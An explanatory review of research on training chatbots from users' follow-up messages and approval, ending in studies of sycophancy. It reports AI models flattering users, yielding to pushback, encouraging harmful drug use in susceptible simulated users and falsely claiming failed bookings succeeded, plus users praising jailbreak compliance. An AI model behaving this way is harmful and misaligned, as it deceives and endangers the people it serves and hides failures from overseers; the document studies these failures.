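The count also depends on whether a person or a model labels the messages, and some of the noise in this kind of data comes from the model's labelling errors. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that they had marked by hand in WildChat and a second collection, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

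Satisfaction is harder to spot than dissatisfaction because few people write "great answer". *WildFeedback* (2024) lists subtler signs of satisfaction, such as following a suggestion, sharing more personal details, joking with the assistant or ending on a friendly note. In the ChatGPT messages that *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) classifies, a short "ok thank you!" often closed a successful exchange, while messages such as "thats still wrong" were among the strongest signs that the user was about to leave. The end of a conversation therefore doesn't show by itself whether the user was satisfied. A complaint, such as one user's "but my friend got a 84/100 so i think u r wrong", may also be mistaken.

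### Measuring satisfaction without clicks

Follow-up messages cover far more conversations than rating clicks do. In the coding tool that Nam and colleagues studied at Google, users clicked thumbs up or down in about 2% of conversations, whereas a program can score the sentiment of any message that follows an answer.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI economists and outside researchers, applied this idea by having a language model read users' messages in context and judge whether the users were satisfied. By mid-2025, positive follow-ups were more than four times as common as negative ones, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). The ratio was about 7 to 1 for conversations about users' feelings and other self-expression, and lowest for multimedia and technical help.

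That looks like the opposite of WildChat, where praise is rare. The results probably differ because the two studies measured different things. "Can you make it shorter?" counts as another attempt with feedback in Jin's scheme, but a reader judging satisfaction could easily decide that the user was content. ChatGPT had also improved since the WildChat conversations, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Limited evidence suggests that the classifier broadly agrees with users' thumbs ratings. In a passage that National Review quotes, Chatterji and colleagues report that messages asking for information or advice scored higher than requests to produce something, both on the classifier and in direct user feedback. The two measures therefore rank these broad kinds of use in the same order, but this doesn't show how often they agree about a single answer.

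Human annotators agreed very little on the same task. OpenAI's researchers did not read users' messages, as OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* explains, so they checked the classifier on public conversations. Thoughtful Technologist's blog post *How People Use ChatGPT* points out that this check used only 149 WildChat conversations, and that human annotators reached a κ of just 0.13 on interaction quality, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. If two annotators each call 80% of interactions good, they agree 68% of the time by chance, and a κ of 0.13 corresponds to only 72% agreement.

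A classifier with poor labels can still compare large groups. Suppose users are satisfied with 90% of advice and 80% of drafted texts, and the classifier is right 75% of the time for both. Its labels will put satisfaction at 70% and 65%. The order is right, but the gap is half its true size and both figures are far too low. The finding that users rate advice more highly is therefore more reliable than the 4-to-1 ratio.

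Detecting satisfaction from a user's next message is much easier when users have to explain what was wrong with a bad reply. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) reports that, with such users, a classifier detected satisfaction with about 75% accuracy from the conversation and the chatbot's reply, and about 95% when it was also given the user's next message. For ordinary users, who didn't have to write feedback after a bad reply, adding the next message raised a combined measure of accuracy only from 65 to 71 out of 100.

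An assistant answers before it sees the user's next message, so training has to turn such messages into something the model can apply when it responds. Researchers have tried this in increasingly detailed ways.

### Simple signs of a good reply

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* uses simple properties of users' replies as feedback, rather than what the users meant. The researchers used 3.1 million chatbot messages from the public version of BlenderBot and as many from its users. They labelled a chatbot message good if the user replied at all, wrote a long enough reply, or wrote one that an existing program classed as positive or joyful. They trained a classifier to predict that label from the conversation up to and including the chatbot's message. To answer a new user, the chatbot generated 20 candidate responses and sent the one with the highest predicted score.

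Crowdworkers compared the results with the original chatbot's responses. In this table, the second column is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost, and a language model judged the last two:

| What counted as good | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| Reply of 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
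| Positive reply of 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| Joyful reply of 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

In this table, only the gains from rewarding long or joyful user replies were clearly larger than chance. Rewarding long replies gave the biggest improvement but made the chatbot less friendly, perhaps because annoyed people write more. For example, the complaint "My tablecloth is polyester and the iron melted it" has nine words, so a five-word rule would count it as approval of the ironing advice. Rewarding joyful replies avoids that mistake, and it halved the share of controversial messages. But the researchers warn that a chatbot trained this way might also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's bad news.

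### Rewriting the answer

Jin and colleagues use the content of the follow-up. Their method resembles the one that Scheurer and colleagues used for annotators' comments, but it takes complaints from real conversations and trains on pairs of answers:

1. A language model finds the follow-ups in which a user tries again with feedback.
2. The model being trained revises its earlier answer in the light of that follow-up.
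3. A reward model scores both answers, and the program discards any revision that scores lower than the original. A further filter removes other low-quality examples.
4. The program pairs the revision, as the preferred answer, with the original.
5. The model trains on these pairs with DPO. It also sees a short description of the user, which a language model has written from that person's past conversations.

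The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. To avoid training it on ChatGPT's text, they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new replies. The users were complaining about ChatGPT's answers, so some of their complaints may not fit Llama's.

They also tested a second method for requests without a follow-up. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model given the description of the user picks the best and worst to form a pair.

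For the main test, OpenAI's o3 model read a user's earlier conversations and judged whether that user would prefer the new answer or ChatGPT's original one. The other two tests are standard ones that involve no particular user. All figures are percentages, and the AlpacaEval column is adjusted for length:

| Training | Judged for the user | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
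| Pairs with answers rewritten from scratch | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Pairs with answers rewritten from follow-ups | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward model, no description of the user | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model, with a description of the user | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

In the second row, the model wrote a new answer without seeing the complaint or its own earlier attempt, and the rest of the training was the same. This version produced 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained on the user-based test and nearly the whole gain on the two standard tests. Follow-ups therefore helped mainly when the judge knew something about the person who wrote them.

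Ten people also judged 50 answers each. They preferred the model trained on follow-ups to the untrained Llama 72.6% of the time. They didn't compare it with the model trained on rewrites from scratch, so the result doesn't show how much the follow-ups contributed.

### Comparing each token with and without the follow-up

A rewritten answer may differ from the original in many ways the user never asked for. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) describes a method that avoids rewriting. It uses the fact that a model can often fix an answer when given the user's complaint. The method shows the model the user's follow-up in advance, then measures how much less likely each token of the original answer becomes.

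For a conversation x, an answer y and a follow-up o, each token y_i gets an advantage:

A_i = log( π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) )

A positive advantage makes the token more probable in future, and a negative one makes it less probable.

In one of their examples, a user wants a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The program puts the original question to the model again, adds the objection as a future message that should guide the answer, and calculates the probability of every token in the reply that the assistant had already given. These probabilities are invented, and the logarithms are natural:

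| Token | Probability without the follow-up | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.60 | 0.66 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.69 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Almost the whole penalty falls on the comma after "YES", where the answer should have stopped. Lowering the comma's probability raises that of its alternatives, including ending the answer there. The probabilities of the later words hardly change, because a model that has already written "YES, water" will probably finish the sentence whatever the user said.

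The six advantages add up to −3.82, so the follow-up makes the whole answer about 45 times less likely. A thumbs-down would rate only the whole answer, and training on it would make "YES" less likely along with the rest, whereas this method makes "YES" slightly more likely. The method also needs only a second calculation of probabilities for the existing text, without a reward model or a new answer.

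Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealized assumptions about how users respond and how the model processes their messages, the total advantage equals the user's hidden reward for the answer minus a normalizing term. Under these assumptions, the method trains the model to give that user what they want, whether or not they are right.

They tested it on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a selection from WildChat, which yielded about 50,000 follow-ups. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models learned from text that they might never have produced themselves. AlpacaEval is again adjusted for length, and IFEval checks whether a model obeys exact instructions, for example about format:

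| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B after SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

Apart from one gain of 8.2 points, the improvements are small. Still, the conversations did notably little harm, even though the training used every kind of follow-up and nobody had labelled the complaints. A follow-up on an unrelated subject should barely change the probabilities, so the model should learn very little from it.

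### The case that follow-ups are too noisy

Liu and colleagues are more sceptical. They studied conversations from WildChat and Arena and found that training a model towards answers that users praised in their follow-ups, and away from those they criticized, can make it worse.

Praise from users can be good evidence of a response's quality on one website and bad evidence on another. In both Arena and WildChat, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and the researchers found examples of users congratulating the model for not refusing an improper request. Many of the requests that led to praise in Arena were attempts to "jailbreak" the model, meaning to get it to break its safety rules, and users offered encouragement to keep it going. In WildChat, where people were mostly doing everyday tasks, the requests that led to praise were the best written of all.

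Complaints looked safer, since refusals made up less than 3% of the answers and were no more common among those that drew complaints. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 complaints from each collection and had a stronger model answer the original requests again, once from scratch and once with the complaint in view. A reward model compared the answers, either with or without seeing the complaint. These are the results for Arena:

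| Comparison | Reward model sees the complaint | Reward model doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| New answer from scratch beats the old answer | 81% | 86% |
| New answer using the complaint beats the old answer | 89% | 61% |
| New answer using the complaint beats the one from scratch | 48% | 19% |

The 19% is less serious than it looks, because the person who asked about candle wax didn't mention polyester, and an answer written for polyester seems too narrow to anyone who has read only the question. The 48% is harder to excuse, because the reward model was given what the user wanted and still didn't favor the answer that used this information over the one that ignored it.

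Training on the new answers also gave mixed results. Using the content of complaints helped on MT-Bench, a test made up of short, human-written questions, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex. Liu and colleagues consider the real-world feedback promising but noisy.

### Judges that miss the correction

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, put much of the blame on the judge. To know for certain which answers were right, they took strong answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model plant one error in each, in four different versions. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account. Then two models tried to improve the faulty answers, with and without feedback from a simulated user. The researchers repeated the test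 on 1,000 real complaints. The table shows how often each model fixed the problem:

| Errors | Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| From real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| From real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

Feedback helped every time, and it helped the weaker model most. But when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared Gemini 3 Flash's two revisions of the planted errors, it chose the revision written without feedback 37.8% of the time and the one written with feedback 27.2% of the time. The rest were ties.

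That preference could be reasonable if both revisions fixed the error and the one without feedback was better written. So the researchers looked only at cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other didn't. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge picked the corrected one 54.6% of the time on planted errors and 34% on real complaints. The remaining cases include ties, which counted as mistakes.

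This makes sense if judging and fixing depend on the same knowledge. As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix unaided, and 72.2% of the time on errors it could fix only with feedback.

The evidence from planted errors is strong because the researchers knew what was wrong. Human annotators largely agreed with the verdicts on whether an error was fixed (κ = 0.81), but agreement was much lower on real complaints (κ = 0.24). The test for real complaints was whether the new answer dealt with the complaint, which favours an answer written with the complaint in view. The researchers also revised only single answers, and a model won't necessarily learn the right lesson from a good revision.

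### Deciding what applies to other people

Some complaints are valid but shouldn't change the answers that everyone else gets. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. They had a model decide whether each real complaint would apply to anyone who asked the same question, and it decided that only 47.9% would. Liu's experiments had no such filter, so they probably included many corrections that helped one person and made the answer worse for others.

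Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, sort the parts of each message instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. Suppose the owner of the melted tablecloth writes, "The iron melted it because it's polyester. Could you give me the steps as a list? And what can I cook tonight?" The method breaks this into three components and compares each with the original question:

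- A "fix" is something that every fully valid answer must have. A warning that a hot iron melts synthetic fabric would probably qualify.
- A "spec" is something that some valid answers have and others don't, such as a numbered list.
- A "null" gives no reliable direction for improving the answer. The question about dinner belongs here.

Two small sets of added parameters, a generalist and a specialist, are then trained. The generalist learns the fixes as default behaviour, using the token comparison that Kleine Buening and colleagues developed. A second term in its loss, similar to a KL penalty, keeps it close to the original model. The specialist is given the question and the generalist's answer, and decides whether an optional refinement would suit the case. If so, it writes guidance for one revision. A person with a cotton tablecloth would therefore be told about synthetic fabric by default,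 but would get a list only if the specialist called for one.

Li and colleagues report strong results on two tests of learning from feedback. Their objection to training on rewritten answers also seems right. A model asked to correct one fact may change the order and style too, and training will then teach those changes as if the user had wanted them. But in their method, the model being trained judges which feedback reflects only one user's preference. If it hasn't learned that irons melt polyester, it may put a user's warning about this in that category.

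### Thanks for a failed attempt

Mistakes in reading users may matter more when a model repeatedly learns from them. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated this with very small models (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters) that worked on 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that seemed successful. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations, called "lives", in an online shop and in customer service, and some lasted a simulated year.

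When the model judged its own work, it improved at first and then got worse. Kongsilp therefore trained a separate model to judge whether an attempt had succeeded from only the user's request and reaction. The first version did well with simulated users who reacted plainly, but it classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise with more than 90% confidence. The second version dealt with users whose manners were more realistic, and it still mistook users politely giving up for success. Three of its five runs collapsed after training on such failures on the first night.

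This can happen even if the reader is seldom wrong. On test data, the second version mistook about 3% of negative reactions for positive ones. Suppose it also recognizes 30% of successes and ignores the rest as unclear. If 80 of 100 attempts succeed, it accepts 24 successes and 0.6 failures, so about 2% of the lessons are bad. If only 20 succeed, it accepts 6 successes and 2.4 failures, so 29% are bad. Weaker models, which have the most to learn, therefore get a higher share of bad lessons. Across 97 of the shopping lives, models tended to end up worse when more of their lessons were failures, with a strong rank correlation of −0.81 between the share of failures and final performance.

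The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five lives stayed close to a model that learned from the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of the models that judged themselves. Their lessons were still accurate but few.

In the customer-service test, interpreting the simulated customers' replies correctly wasn't enough, because the customers couldn't tell whether the agent had succeeded. They saw only the conversation, not the database where the agent was supposed to make the change. Their thanks were sincere, but 80% of what the agent then learned came from failed attempts. Similarly, a user who asks how to remove candle wax may write "Perfect, thanks!" before plugging in the iron and finding out whether the advice works.

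### Why the results differ

Follow-up messages are most useful when the user has seen the outcome and judges it correctly. Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed to the faulty step in a maths solution without correcting it. Training on the revised solutions raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users were reliable because the researchers based the comments on human annotators' step-by-step checks. A real student may blame the wrong step or insist on a friend's wrong answer.

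Complaints also lose value for training as models improve, even if they were correct. Those in WildChat are about mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which a newer model can often avoid on its own, as the 86% for Liu's answers from scratch suggests. A company could avoid this problem by training on fresh complaints about its own latest model, but most of the public experiments couldn't, because few recent conversations are available.

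Filtering had the largest measured effect. In Jin's experiments with real conversations, training on rewritten answers raised the score on the user-based test by 2.5 points without the quality filters and by more than 20 with them. So most raw follow-ups were of little use, as Liu and colleagues would expect. However, the main filter was a reward model, and Don-Yehiya's results suggest that automatic judges tend to miss corrections that depend on something only the user knew. A filter strict enough to remove jailbreak attempts may therefore also remove useful corrections, such as the one about the polyester tablecloth. That could be why Jin's rewritten answers had only a small advantage over answers written from scratch on the standard tests, though those tests were also poorly suited to showing one.

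## When pleasing users and serving them come apart

Few people click the rating buttons, and it is hard to tell from their messages whether they are satisfied. Even if a company knew exactly how much every user liked every answer, it would still have to decide whether to train its assistant to give answers that users like.

### The argument for approval

The case for doing so has three premises:

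1. Users know what they want.
2. An answer that users approve of more usually does them more good.
3. This link between approval and benefit survives when training pushes approval as high as it will go.

If all three are true, approval is close to an ideal reward. It costs almost nothing to collect, and the company doesn't have to decide what is good for its users.

People know their own goals. No rater knows better than the tablecloth's owner that the wax should come out and the cloth should stay intact. But people are less consistent about what kind of assistant they want. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they expected of AI. Yet in their own experiment, participants were less satisfied with an assistant instructed to put accuracy first than with one that had no such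 instruction.

Whether the second premise holds depends on when people judge an answer. Suppose the owner writes, "The hottest setting will melt the wax fastest, right?" One answer confidently agrees. Another says to check the label first, because some fabrics melt. The first is more pleasant to read, and a user who rates it immediately may well prefer it, but a user who rates it after ironing polyester won't. People can see a rewritten email or a poem before they judge it, so the premise holds for a great many ordinary requests. It fails when an answer is wrong about something the user can't check, or when the harm comes after the rating.

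Training a model to maximise approval is riskier than using approval to measure helpfulness. Suppose 80% of users approve of helpful answers and 40% approve of unhelpful ones, so approval is a good guide to helpfulness. But one unhelpful answer in a thousand flatters the user so well that 95% approve. These answers are too rare to affect the averages much, so an analyst who compared approval with helpfulness would find nothing wrong. A model trained to earn approval, however, gains more from them than from helpful answers, so training makes them common. Meta's models, which learned to say goodbye from training on heart reactions, are a fairly harmless example. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model earns approval by agreeing or flattering at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

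### ChatGPT's April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said that it flattered people, but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In one widely shared example, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication.

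By Sunday, OpenAI could tell from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) to reduce the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update included fresher data, changes to how ChatGPT used its memory of users, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

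Before launch, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy. The expert testers didn't name sycophancy as a problem, but some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

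The company then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let behavioural problems block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for invented facts and deception mostly to track progress. Because it had released this update without an announcement, it also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

### What the account establishes about the cause

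OpenAI is tentative about how much training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the episode. It calls its explanation an "early assessment", says that each change "may have played a part", and describes user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. People often cite the episode as proof that such training makes a model sycophantic, but OpenAI doesn't report training the same update with and without the thumbs reward and comparing the results, which would settle the matter.

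OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before it combines them, and it says that each of these had looked beneficial alone. An invented example shows how such a process can miss a problem. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.30 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.12 towards flattery:

| Changes included | Lead of the frank answer |
|---|---|
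| None | +0.30 |
| Any one | +0.18 |
| Any two | +0.06 |
| All three | −0.06 |

Each of the three changes passes when tested alone, because the model still gives the frank answer. It gives the flattering answer only when all three are combined, so it makes little sense to single out one as the cause. If the thumbs reward was one of the three, removing it would have fixed the model, but so would removing either of the others.

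It is also unclear how new the thumbs reward was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, says the company already used thumbs feedback to teach its models, and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on "short-term feedback". The longer account says the update added the thumbs reward. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used thumbs feedback in some other way.

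The evidence about measurement is much stronger than the evidence about training. The A/B test favoured a model that OpenAI withdrew within days, so a model can get good approval figures even when its developer considers it harmful, whatever caused the harmful behaviour. User feedback also helped expose the problem after the model's full public release, so complaints can be useful even when average approval is misleading.

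### Raters and reward models that prefer agreement

Controlled experiments can separate causes that the GPT-4o update mixed together. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all of them gave warmer feedback on a text when the user said they liked it. When a user objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, one model's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

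The researchers then looked for the source in 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic's crowdworkers had made for Bai and colleagues. GPT-4 described how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 qualities, such as truthfulness and empathy. A statistical model used those descriptions to predict which response the worker had chosen, and was right 71.3% of the time. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single quality changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, so these workers gave some extra weight to agreement but didn't prefer flattery to truth in general.

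A reward for agreeing with users matters most when the truth is hard to recognise. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comment. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It favoured the correction more often when the correction explained why the user was wrong, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers usually preferred the explained correction, but they also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

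These crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so a desire to have their own beliefs confirmed can't explain their errors. They had no internet access, and the agreeable answers were the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. The test therefore measures how well non-experts reject very persuasive falsehoods, which is harder than most rating work.

Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. When researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. But Claude 2 repeated them more often as its reinforcement learning progressed, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked it.

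### How training amplifies a small preference

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains why the same kind of training can either increase or reduce sycophancy. It divides the possible answers to prompts containing a false belief into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. The effect of training depends on which group earns the higher reward.

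In the simplest case, every agreeing answer has one score and every correcting answer another. If the agreeing answers lead by a gap g, and β is the weight of the KL penalty, the best policy under the usual RLHF objective has

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(g/β)

Suppose the model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time before reinforcement learning, so the odds are 0.25. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons, which gives a gap of 0.5 under the Bradley–Terry formula. The last column shows what happens if they choose the correcting answer 62% of the time instead:

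| KL weight β | Agrees after training, if raters favour agreement | Agrees after training, if raters favour correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 97% | 0.2% |

Under the ideal policy, a mild preference among raters becomes a nearly fixed habit. Real training stops well short of that policy, so the actual changes are smaller but go in the same direction. Training can amplify agreement with a false belief only if the model sometimes agrees with it to begin with.

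Real scores also vary among flattering answers and among correcting ones, and strong optimisation favours the highest scores. A few flattering answers with exceptionally high scores can therefore increase sycophancy even if correcting answers score better on average, much like the rare flattering answers that 95% of users like.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. As the theory predicts, picking the highest-scoring of several answers made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. A similar split could explain the mixed results for Claude 2, with agreement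 scoring higher for some kinds of request and correction for others.

Sycophancy also has sources other than preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of five open model families on multiple-choice questions. Claims in the prompt had some influence on even the base models' answers, and a professor's claim had more influence than an unreliable stranger's. But when a user objected without giving a reason, the base models mostly kept their answers, while the released assistants gave up more than half of the correct answers they had held least firmly.

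This habit of giving in was already present after SFT, before any training on preferences. In the Tülu 3 family, the SFT version gave in most often and preference training lowered the rate, while in OLMo 2 the rate rose at every stage. These were mainly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters giving one-letter answers, so the pattern may differ in larger models that reason before answering. Even so, an assistant trained without users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings or raters' preferences would probably still be somewhat sycophantic.

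### Learning which users are easy to please

Agreement is a crude way to earn approval, because it treats all users alike. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn a more selective way. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models supplied the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers trained the model on those ratings with KTO. They used the updated model in the next round.

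The experiments used situations where the user's approval and interests could differ. In one, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down if the assistant admitted it. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged the drug use and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded.

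In a later, more realistic version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to identify the susceptible 2% from background information about each user. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In the main experiment, the background information hinted that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint.

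This would probably look like progress in an A/B test. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of both the old and the new model, while approval among the susceptible 2% rises from 20% to 90%. Overall approval then rises from 78.8% to 80.2% and no group is less satisfied, but the whole gain comes from harming vulnerable people.

Standard tests didn't reliably detect the behaviour either. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from before, because those tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

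Two safeguards only partly worked. Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This improved the model's scores on public tests but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each training round. That often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about the booking to talking users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

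The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows how training on such feedback changes a model, but not how many real users would give it. The 2% result makes that question less important, since even a small number of such users may be enough to produce harmful behaviour. The same harmful behaviours appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

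### What agreeable assistants do to people

Flattery matters because it does more than make conversations nicer. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) criticized research on sycophancy for testing models without studying how people perceive them. Several large experiments now study those perceptions.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. Eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. When readers had blamed the writer, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time.

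In one experiment from Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a more critical model. After eight exchanges, those who had talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would therefore have favoured the sycophantic model, even though it left people less willing to repair the relationship.

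A separate experiment with written scenarios tested whether tone caused the effect. Neither the answer's tone, warm or machine-like, nor whether people thought a person or an AI had written it made a significant difference to their judgements of the conflict. The endorsement itself seems to have caused the effect. This is encouraging for developers because it suggests that an assistant can stop endorsing everything and still be friendly.

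The effects above all came from a single conversation. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Most had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with an assistant that affirmed them, stayed neutral or challenged them, and a control group had none. Compared with the neutral group, people with the affirming assistant became more inclined to take problems to it instead of to friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70).

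The difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. People in the affirming group spent as much time with others as the neutral group did, and their emotional well-being was no worse. The researchers also chose dilemmas in which the user was considering something unwise, where affirmation would do the most harm. So there is good evidence that people like affirmation more than it helps them, but much weaker evidence that it does lasting damage to the average user.

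### Sycophancy in 2026

Naveed and Fain published the most recent of these measurements in November 2026. They gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions: none, to put accuracy first, to be gently agreeable, or to agree even at the cost of accuracy. In the pressure test, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. All figures are percentages:

| Instructions | Correct without pressure | Correct after pressure | Accepts the user's framing | Sides with both parties to a dispute |
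|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0 | 81.9 | 20.3 | 19.4 |
| None | 54.3 | 59.6 | 50.5 | 24.6 |
| Gently agreeable | 53.6 | 44.7 | 58.8 | 40.7 |
| Agree above all | 53.6 | 8.7 | 71.6 | 62.7 |

The first two columns come from different sets of questions, so they can't be compared with each other. The instructions had little effect on the model's knowledge, but they changed whether its answers reflected that knowledge. A short instruction recovered 22 points of accuracy under pressure. Much of this model's sycophancy therefore comes from how it responds by default.

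Another 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as the four-day week, with one of the four versions. Those who used the accurate version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5 and their trust at 3.73, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for those who used the default version, which had no instructions. The openly sycophantic versions did no better than the default. Perhaps the default already agreed with people about as much as they want.

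In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's help, and all four versions led to emails of about the same quality. So the accurate version lost approval without any measurable benefit, at least on this easy task. Naveed and Fain also point out that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed with people. People may have disliked how the accurate version disagreed, and a more tactful version might not have lost any approval.

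Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study in which an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of real conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. These rates are lower than Cheng's 51%, but they aren't comparable because Cheng's figure covers only disputes in which readers had already blamed the user. Both studies found sycophancy in personal matters, where there is no established right answer and the user has given only one side of the story.

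### Would hired raters do better?

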